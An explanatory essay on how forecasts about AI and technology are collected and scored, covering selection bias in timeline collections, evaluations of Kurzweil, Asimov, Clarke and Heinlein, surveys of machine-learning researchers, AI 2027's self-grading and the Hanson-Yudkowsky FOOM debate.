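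Collectors can also bias the record by overlooking *reverse predictions*, which are statements that something will not happen by a certain date. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also included several estimates of 70 years from a group of people who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors had recorded only the first answer, and its 70-year figure came from the question.

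Early predictions of what machines would not do before a certain date are easy to miss. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported a study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Someone looking for predictions of when human-level AI would arrive could pass over this estimate, although it suggests more caution than the famous forecasts of the time.

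People who expect AI to arrive late sometimes have no occasion to say so. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If each person expects AI in the middle of their decade (2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095), the median for all ten is 2050, but the median for the five who mention it is 2025.

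Selection also happens before anyone writes a forecast, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join the field. Suppose seven equally well-informed students guess that AI is 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 years away, an average of 50 years. If only the three who expect it within 40 years join the field, the average among researchers will be 30 years, even if every researcher publishes a forecast.

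AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this selection bias makes the predictions in the record too early by "roughly decades". The evidence is indirect, and is largely that AGI researchers expect AI sooner than other AI researchers do. They might expect it sooner because they know something their colleagues don't, and the difference alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

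Publication bias is easier to measure, because surveys are less prone to it. People usually agree to take a survey before seeing the questions, answering is quick, and anonymity leaves them little reason to say something striking. AI Impacts compared seven survey medians with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three medians were later than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one was two years earlier, and three were within the statements' range. AI Impacts estimated the typical effect at less than a decade. The comparison is rough, particularly because two of the seven medians came from Kruel's interviews, which are also in the collection of statements. Nor can it detect the effect of who joins the field, because surveys of AI researchers also leave out people who didn't join.

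### Michie's survey of 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973, in *Nature*) reports the only known check of this kind on the early forecasts, a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) No such machine existed in 2022, fifty years after the poll, so the largest group was right.

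Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median answer in Michie's survey at 50 years, longer than in almost all surveys since. She noted that respondents seem to have had only five options, so people who thought 35 years may have chosen 50. But if everybody in the field had expected AI in 20 years, they would not have given these answers.

Grace counted 63 answers in Michie's poll, but only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the original MIRI collection. A twelfth entry was apparently Michie's poll again. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) had included the poll's results, and the collection listed them as a separate survey.

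After editing, six predictions from before 1980 remained. All six had timelines of less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

The six also differ from the people in Michie's poll. At most 59% of his respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years, so the chance that six respondents picked at random would all have expected it is at most 0.59⁶, or about 4%. The chance that all six would have said less than 30 years is even lower. The people who published early forecasts were therefore probably more optimistic than those who answered the poll.

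Timing may be another reason, besides publication bias. Most of the early forecasts date from before 1971, and by 1972 researchers had seen more of their projects run into trouble. AI Impacts criticised Armstrong and Sotala for comparing Michie's poll with statements mostly from recent decades, a much larger gap in dates. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of asking different people from the effect of asking at a different time.

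Michie's article shows how a researcher can write about the future of AI without giving a date that collectors of predictions could record. He thought that complete but primitive "working models" of a thinking machine were "not very far off", but did not address how long it would take to bring them close to human performance. Muehlhauser suggests that most early AI scientists may have been more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but had less motivation to say so in print. Shannon was unusual in putting his caution in writing.

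AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives very little detail about the poll's methods, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He doesn't report how many people declined to take part, and nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

### How a minority can dominate the record

Published forecasts can give a misleading picture of expert opinion. Suppose that 20 out of 100 experts expect AI soon and 80 don't. Half of the 20 publish a forecast because they think the subject is urgent, but only 5% of the 80 do. The record then contains ten forecasts of early AI and four of later AI, so 71% of published forecasts are of early AI, although only 20% of experts expect it.

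The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

published odds = true odds × (publication rate of those who say "soon" / publication rate of the rest)

Here the true odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the first group is ten times as likely to publish. The published odds are 2.5, which is the same as 71%. Someone who knew that the ratio was ten could divide by it and recover the true figure. Without the ratio, the same 14 forecasts are compatible with very different fields:

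| How many times as likely the first group is to publish | True share who expect AI soon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 11% |

Collecting more forecasts doesn't help. With 1,000 experts and the same publication rates, the record would contain 100 forecasts of early AI and 40 of later AI, so 71% would still predict early AI. The usual margin of error would shrink, so readers would become more confident in the wrong estimate.

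A ratio of ten is only an illustration. AI Impacts' estimate of less than a decade suggests the bias in recent public statements is fairly modest. But all the surveys behind that estimate date from 2005 or later, so they are weak evidence about publication in the 1950s and 60s.

### What collectors can correct

People collecting forecasts can avoid some selection effects by fixing their search rules in advance. For example, they could decide to search sources of a given type and period for a forecast from each person who presented a paper at a particular conference. They should count each person once, record "not by 2050" as carefully as "by 2050", and list the people for whom they found nothing, so that readers can see how many are missing, though not what they thought.

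The forecasts in *Timelines to Transformative AI* show why it is difficult to collect a balanced sample of predictions. The collector started with well-known people, but many of them had made no recent prediction. The predictions of the rest leaned heavily in one direction. Suspecting that the search had favoured people with short timelines, the collector also sought out the economist Robin Hanson's views. Reporting this lets readers take it into account. But if collectors keep adding people until a sample looks balanced, the result depends on their own idea of balance.

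The same advice applies to interpreting the predictions. When Armstrong released the data in *AI timeline prediction data*, he encouraged other people to produce their own median dates. He told them to choose their criteria in advance and use a copy of the spreadsheet that left out his estimates.

Surveys of living experts are a useful check on published forecasts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll that included the participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were included whether or not they had volunteered a prediction, though people who attend such a conference may not be typical of the field. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that answers questions every month and has begun to answer an earlier question again. This lets researchers follow the views of people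 who might never have published a forecast.

Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts reports modest evidence that people give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a certain year than when asked in which year it will reach a certain probability. Question wording, rather than who published, may therefore explain a gap of a few years between a survey and a set of public statements.

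Nobody can now survey the whole field as it was in 1960, but an evaluator can still work out the lowest and highest possible share of experts who expected AI soon. In the example with 100 experts, 10 are on record as expecting AI soon and 86 published nothing. If none of the 86 expected AI soon, the true share is 10%, and if all of them did, it is 96%. Suppose a survey then gets answers from 60 of the 86, and 7 of those expect AI soon. The known total rises to 17 and 26 people are still missing, so the share must be between 17% and 43%.

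About 17 of the 63 people who answered the question in Michie's poll (27%) expected human-level AI within 20 years. If the other four of the 67 participants skipped the question, the share of all participants who expected this was between 25% and 31%, whatever those four believed. But if the organisers had approached 134 people, the share of that larger group could have been anywhere from 13% to 66%.

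## How do evaluators score a large body of predictions, and why do their totals differ?

Evaluators scoring a large body of predictions have to decide what counts as one prediction, who will judge it, and what to do when the verdict is unclear. Different choices can produce very different totals from the same text. Ray Kurzweil counted 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or nearly correct, while volunteers who scored the same predictions gave him 42%.

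### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil scored 147 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him a score of 86%. "Essentially correct" covers things he thought were only a few years away. He argued that his predictions were for decades, not specific years, so small delays shouldn't count against him.

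Kurzweil's own count of the predictions in the book varied. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another of his self-assessments, in which he counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a combined success rate of 94%.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on the MIRI collection, wanted judges other than Kurzweil. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), he first scored ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early wouldn't all have judged the same ones. They rated each statement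 as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide.

The first group of volunteers rated 42% of statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Some volunteers rated far more statements than others, but giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference. Using a second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, lowered the true or weakly true share by 12 points to 30% and raised the false or weakly false share to 57%.

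How an evaluator divides the text into predictions can also change the total. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, for a score of 50%. An evaluator who treated the two as a single prediction would probably have marked it false, for a score of 0%. Neither way of counting is obviously right, but the second statement was much safer than the first. When evaluators count such statements separately, a writer who adds a safe statement to every bold one would score about 50% even if all the bold ones were false.

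Splitting can't explain most of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers, though. Armstrong's list had 25 more statements than Kurzweil's. If all 25 had been false, and the volunteers had otherwise agreed with Kurzweil, he would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from different verdicts on the same claims.

Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons for this. Kurzweil might have overestimated how widespread new technologies were, or the volunteers might not have heard of recent products. He might also have used "common" to mean that anyone could buy something, while the volunteers took it to mean that they would see it around them. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many verdicts changed, which would help separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about words. Another suggested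 reversing half of the predictions, so that some judges would rate "X will be common" and others "X will not be common". If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second said "true", the two figures would add up to more than 100%, which would show that judges tended to agree with whatever they read.

Kurzweil complained that his critics chose which predictions to discuss. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong, who included the whole set.

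In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, using 34 volunteers to rate 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about another 10%. As expected, Kurzweil did worse over 20 years than over ten, but the figures may exaggerate how many separate mistakes he made. The volunteers unanimously rejected only five statements, and all five assumed that virtual reality would be convincing and widely used, so a single mistake was counted at least five times.

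### One prediction with two verdicts

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A critic marked this false, but Kurzweil replied that it was true.

He argued that music players and smartphones are both personal and computers, so the prediction covers more than what shops sell as "personal computers". People carried these devices in shirt and jacket pockets or on their belts, and some wore a small iPod as a pin. Manufacturers wove health monitors into undergarments and built computers into hearing aids. He had also written "commonly", which doesn't mean all computers.

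His point about personal computers is reasonable, since in the 1990s a pocket-sized computer had no settled name. But the prediction has three conditions, and his examples tend to meet only two. The phone in a shirt pocket is a personal computer and was common by 2009, but it isn't embedded in the shirt. The monitor in the undergarment is embedded, but few people owned one. A hearing aid is neither clothing nor jewelry. The iPod worn as a pin comes closest, although the wearer attaches it and can take it off.

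In the same book, Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would be embedded in walls, tables, chairs, clothing, jewelry and bodies. A computer embedded in a wall is part of the wall, so by a computer embedded in a jacket he probably meant one built into it, not one carried in its pocket. This favors the critic's reading, though a judge could still reasonably choose "weakly false" over "false", because Kurzweil correctly expected people to have small computers on them all day.

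An evaluator who accepts a separate example for each word of a prediction will mark many more predictions true than one who wants a single example that fits the whole sentence. A reader who scored Armstrong's ten randomly chosen predictions gave Kurzweil only 10–20%, and thought his own score was lower mainly because he required every part of a prediction to be right.

### Three science fiction writers

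Holden Karnofsky wanted to test the predictions of people who had thought seriously about the future but weren't famous for being right. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he didn't compare them with other writers first.

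Arb's staff collected about a third of the three men's nonfiction, in 475 files, and ignored their fiction. They searched it for predictions, partly by hand and partly with software that looked for typical phrases, and dropped any unrelated to technology. With the help of contractors, they marked each prediction correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the author's average for his dated predictions. The project took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell it changed because of their corrections.

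Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out the ambiguous ones:

| | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, technology, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
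| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Asimov's score ranges from 44% to 83%, depending on the column. The last column is the fairest test, but it includes so few predictions that one different verdict could change a writer's score substantially. Clarke made 277 of the 389 predictions counted in the first column, so a combined score for the three writers would mostly reflect his record.

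Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive because the predictions were detailed and not obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke's record was solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's was poor. One of Heinlein's predictions was certain to be right because he wrote in one place that the common cold would still have no cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

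The column for difficult predictions depends on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). Scorers had to guess how a prediction would have sounded at the time. Hindsight bias could make correct predictions more likely than incorrect ones to lose the "difficult" label, which would make the writers look worse. Karnofsky describes a possible case, Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact each other anywhere on Earth and do business from Bali as well as from London. The scorers first rated it difficult, then lowered the rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

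He concluded that the three writers were collectively "mediocre" but far from hopeless. He admitted that there is no numerical benchmark for how many correct predictions would be good, and that other people might read the same results differently. The results also bear on his own work, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and skeptics had replied that nobody can foresee such things. He thought that if casual remarks by novelists came true almost half the time, careful modern forecasts about AI deserved to be taken seriously. But even the most difficult predictions in the set describe particular devices and journeys, and success with those may not carry over to predicting how a whole society will change.

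Karnofsky did not ask Arb to estimate how confident the writers were, because he considers that a separate question. For example, a 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to have been 90–95% confident, so he called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that people can be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions that are fairly likely to come true. Both can be right. Muehlhauser's point matters to a reader deciding whether to believe Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence, while Karnofsky's matters more to one looking for ideas worth investigating.

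The blogger Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly, and Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* mentions his view as a dissent from scores of this kind. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and decided that all of them had poor records. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and left several others without a percentage because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future. He thought they failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about.

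Luu's score of 7% for Kurzweil and Kurzweil's own score of 86% cover different sets of predictions. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as if the 86% referred to it. For contrast, Luu also scored people he remembered as good predictors, and he acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, largely by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones, so his score is hard to compare with Asimov's 44%.

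### Unclear verdicts

Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions out of his percentages, whereas Armstrong kept undecided ratings in the total when calculating the 42%. Other evaluators give half credit for partly correct predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers 69 forecasts from an annual review of AI, graded by the same team that made them. It reports 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

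The table applies four rules to each record. For Kurzweil's own assessment, it counts both "essentially correct" and "partially correct" as unclear.

| Record | Right, unclear, wrong | Unclear left out | Unclear is wrong | Unclear is half right | Unclear is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23, 14, 29 | 44% | 35% | 45% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129, 48, 148 | 47% | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19, 7, 41 | 32% | 28% | 34% | 39% |
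| Kurzweil, by Armstrong's volunteers | 42%, 12%, 46% | 48% | 42% | 48% | 54% |
| Kurzweil, by himself | 115, 29, 3 | 97% | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| State of AI Report | 33, 13, 23 | 59% | 48% | 57% | 67% |

For most of these records, leaving out the unclear cases gives nearly the same total as counting them as half right. Leaving them out is equivalent to assuming they would have come true as often as the others, which in most of these records is close to half the time. Counting them all as right instead of all as wrong raises the total by 11 to 21 points. None of these rules brings Kurzweil's total close to the volunteers'.

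The rule for counting partial hits has a much larger effect when many of the verdicts are unclear. In 2026 the State of AI Report graded ten of its forecasts from the previous year and found two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The report tells readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion" because the forecasters graded their own predictions, and it publishes a reason for every verdict.

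### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

The percentage of predictions that were correct can't show whether forecasters knew how uncertain they were. Katja Grace's 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers allows a better test, because the researchers attached probabilities to their dates. For each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, Grace asked how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it.

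Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the median answers in February 2023. The evaluator judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21.

To get this score, the evaluator needed a single probability for each task. Grace had defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of choosing to, so the evaluator checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by 2023 and compared the results with forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. The researchers hadn't given a probability for that exact date, so he used the highest of their three probabilities whose date had already passed. If they gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored the forecast as 10%. He also used 10% for the four tasks whose 10% date was still in the future.

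The published answers are enough to reproduce the calculation:

| Probability used | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125. Six achieved tasks that the evaluator scored at 10% account for 4.86 of the 6.80, so rounding down seems to have made the researchers look much worse than they were. He thought the rounding penalised them unfairly.

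Rounding down made almost no difference to the total score. If the probability instead rises in a straight line between the dates the researchers gave, their forecast for writing simple Python programs becomes 24% instead of 10%. AI did achieve this, so the penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.57. Their forecast for beating people at the game Angry Birds becomes 80% instead of 50%. AI hadn't done this, so the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.64. Across all 32 tasks, the straight-line method gives a score of about 0.216. Rounding down raised the penalties for tasks that AI achieved and lowered them for the others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

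Whether 0.21 is a good score is less clear. The researchers would have done worse if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away (0.26) or had come one and a half times sooner (0.29). The evaluator also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. But someone who knew only that about 31% of the tasks would be achieved, and gave each task that probability, would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, but the comparison suggests that the researchers were better at judging the overall pace of progress than at predicting which tasks would be achieved first.

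The score also depends on a few debatable verdicts. It was 0.19 until Scott Alexander, a blogger working on a similar project, questioned some of the judgements. The evaluator then reversed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best human players of the game StarCraft and, after trying it with ChatGPT, that AI could explain moves in computer games. The first change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The second added 0.80 to the total penalty, which accounts for the entire increase. Alexander also thought that AI could write a good high-school essay by 2023. If the evaluator had agreed, the score would have risen again, to about 0.24.

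### The second survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander at first found the 2016 survey answers astonishingly accurate. He counted six tasks that the researchers had predicted too early and six too late. But Grace had repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and mostly different researchers, and the new answers were terrible.

AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the second group expected and none later. It had already achieved some of them when Grace ran the survey. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that the survey asked only about tasks AI had not yet achieved. But their estimates were also too late for five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Their median estimates for those tasks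 ranged from four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers had no real model of when AI would manage a task and gave a number of years that sounded right, always about five to ten for tasks that seemed fairly hard. Someone who always answers "in six years" will be right in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022. If everyone had answered this way, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas they wouldn't have moved at all if everyone had kept to their original dates. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

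This is a good reason to think luck helped the first group, but it doesn't show that luck was the only factor. The five ChatGPT tasks all depended on the same advance in language models, so the second group's failures on them are closer to one large mistake than five separate ones. The first group may also have known something, since keeping half of the original dates' position suggests more than a fixed habit. Scoring the predictions again now could settle more of this, because the first group gave 2026 as the 50% date for 15 of the 32 tasks.

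### AI 2027's grades for itself

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, its authors graded their own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For quantities such as revenue and test scores, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, instead of counting hits and misses. A score of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

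Their overall figure is 58–66%, depending on whether they take the mean or the median. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. Combining all 15 predictions directly would have given 75% or 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they considered this weaker evidence about the pace of AI than its measured abilities. Their reason is sensible, although they gave it after they knew the results. The method they chose also made their scenario look less accurate, which counts in their favour.

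One of the grades depends on whether the forecasters' prediction is taken from their published graph or from the model behind it. The graph, which showed how long a programming task AI would be able to complete, contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted but 1.04 times as fast as the model predicted. The 0.66 figure better reflects what readers were told, though 1.04 is a better test of the forecasters' reasoning.

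They were also behind on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that the scenario's estimate for early 2025 was too high because it predated a study that found AI tools slowed programmers down. The project's later estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Much of the error was in the starting estimate, although comparing the two figures makes it look as though almost nothing changed during the year.

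The authors graded the scenario's descriptive parts more generously, judging most of them on schedule. They acknowledged that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it. A reader objected that other statements were too vague to grade, such as one that companies would update their models "frequently". The scenario was clearly wrong about the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. The authors put the real lead at zero to two months.

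Unlike Kurzweil, they concluded that reality had fallen behind their predictions and used the result to revise their forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Scoring with language models

Most of this work is slow, and a language model could do some of it cheaply. Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, tested this on one newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. He had one model list the article's predictions about technology, then had a model mark them on Arb's three-level scale.

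Arb found 14 predictions in the article. In the run that Spicer reports, the model found ten of these and gave seven of them the same score as Arb did, so its results matched Arb's for half of the 14. Two of the four predictions it missed were about birth rates, which it may not have classified as technological. The other two were about space, where it probably merged several predictions into one.

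The true level of agreement may be lower than seven in ten, because Spicer adjusted his instructions several times to bring the scores closer to those of Arb, which had generally scored more generously. He also reports no test on a second article. Two judges who picked one of three scores at random would agree a third of the time. The number of predictions found in the same article also varied between runs, from 6 to 17 for GPT-4o, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and from 12 to 17 for the newer o1. The main attraction is speed, since each request took about two minutes. But Spicer did not try to automate collecting the texts, which had taken Arb five of its eight weeks.

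A language model's training text also covers how things turned out. Suppose somebody wrote in 1983 that computers would soon be "part of every home". A model trained on text about smartphones might restate this as a prediction that most households would own a device connected to the internet, and then mark it correct. Human judges can make the same mistake, but a model could repeat it across thousands of texts before anyone noticed. Spicer may have increased this risk by telling the model to make each prediction as specific as possible, which could lead it to add details that weren't in the original. Its versions were generally more specific than Arb's.

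Spicer did not test for this, but a test would be fairly easy. The model could quote the words that support each part of its version, and a person could delete any unsupported part before anyone gives a verdict. For recent predictions, an evaluator could also have an older model, trained before the outcome, restate the same remarks. If the newer model's versions came true noticeably more often than the older model's, the newer model would probably be using its knowledge of what happened.

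## Who was right in an old debate that contains few dated predictions?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent years debating whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They began in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and added further summaries up to 2013. The collected text is about 700 pages long but contains few clear predictions. People still cite the debate as evidence of which man understands AI better.

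Yudkowsky thought that an AI might improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours. He called this "FOOM". Hanson also expected AI to make the economy grow very quickly, but he thought that many AIs, their owners and the businesses around them would improve together, with no single project producing all the growth. Neither man said when his scenario would happen, so Yudkowsky isn't refuted by the fact that no project had overtaken the rest of the world by October 2026. An evaluator therefore has to rely on smaller claims that the two men made during the debate.

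### The surprise test

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn collected these smaller claims in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). Using one document made it harder to pick only someone's best or worst predictions, and each man provided a baseline for the other. 1a3orn mostly included claims that the text affirms more than once, and only those on which the next 15 years had produced strong evidence. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. 1a3orn had skimmed parts of the debate and thought the most likely serious mistake was missing a major statement.

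In principle, an evaluator can measure surprise with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For example, Hanson thought that *whole-brain emulation*, a detailed scan of a human brain running on a computer, was marginally more likely to arrive before human-level AI than after it. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. Suppose that Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 80%. If AI comes first, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.45, or about 1.8 in Yudkowsky's favour. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain, the ratio would be only 2.2, because Hanson had hedged. 1a3orn accordingly counted this topic as a small point for Yudkowsky. But the 45% and 80% are guesses, and for most topics in the debate an evaluator has even less information for estimating the probabilities.

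### 1a3orn's verdicts

Yudkowsky's clearest success concerned Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give computers common sense by entering a huge number of facts by hand. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and expected serious AI projects to import its facts if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in the system with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know nothing about the real world. 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky was obviously right, since the best modern systems don't need Cyc's facts. Hanson had partly conceded by 2011, when he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format.

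Hanson did better on whether AI systems could share what they had learned, which matters because sharing would make it harder for one project to pull ahead. In 2008, Yudkowsky pointed to the variety of AI designs as an obstacle, and added that even if two AIs of the same design learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge. Most leading systems have since converged on one kind of neural network, the transformer. Engineers routinely adapt language models to handle images, and can average the internal numbers of two related image generators to get a working mixture.

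1a3orn also sided with Hanson on whether an improvement to one AI would help others. Yudkowsky had written that if AI projects kept using completely different designs, an AI's improvements to itself would "definitely stay put, not spread". By 2023, a better transformer could help with speech, text and images.

The last of the clearer verdicts, and perhaps the most important in 1a3orn's view, was about computing power. Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". He estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". This is a good description of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. AlexNet was a neural network run on graphics chips,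 which allowed it to be much larger than earlier networks and still be trained in a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning projects doubled about every six months.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson's record was a little better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently might call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

### Did 1a3orn read the debate correctly?

Some readers thought that 1a3orn had given Hanson too much credit. Hanson said that AI would need a great deal of human knowledge, and today's language models do need it, but he agreed with Lenat that people would first have to enter much of it by hand. In a comment on a related post, Zack Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that machines able to use Cyc would be feasible well before machines able to use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding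 raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence. Someone who agreed with him in 2008 would have found GPT-4 very surprising.

Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc dates from 2008, but his comment about old methods and cheap hardware must date from 2011 or later, because he cites the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A single document may therefore contain a forecaster's earlier and later views, and the evaluator's verdict can depend on which views they quote.

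Readers also disagreed about sharing. Some would have given this point to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train new models from scratch, and averaging two models generally works only if they started from the same partly trained model. He seems to have been right about his example of the apples, which concerned AIs that had learned separately, because averaging fails in that case. He was wrong to expect the great variety of designs to last, and Hanson deserves credit for predicting that it wouldn't.

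Yudkowsky's claim about improvements that "stay put" was conditional on projects using completely different designs. Projects don't, so a strict evaluator would call the claim void and mark only the assumption behind it as wrong. The claim was also about an AI improving itself, whereas human researchers made most of the improvements that 1a3orn cites, and they often publish their results.

Claims about computing power, like Simon's remark about machines doing any human job, can be about what is possible or about what someone expects. Nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop couldn't run a human-level mind if the program were good enough. Yudkowsky has since blamed the heavy use of hardware on "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". He may be right, but he had also said what he expected AI to depend on, and so far Hanson's expectation has been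 much closer to what has happened.

The overall result also depends on how the topics are counted. On 1a3orn's five clearer topics, Hanson wins three to two. But his successes on sharing knowledge and sharing improvements both follow largely from his correct prediction that designs would converge. Counting those two topics as one makes the score two to two.

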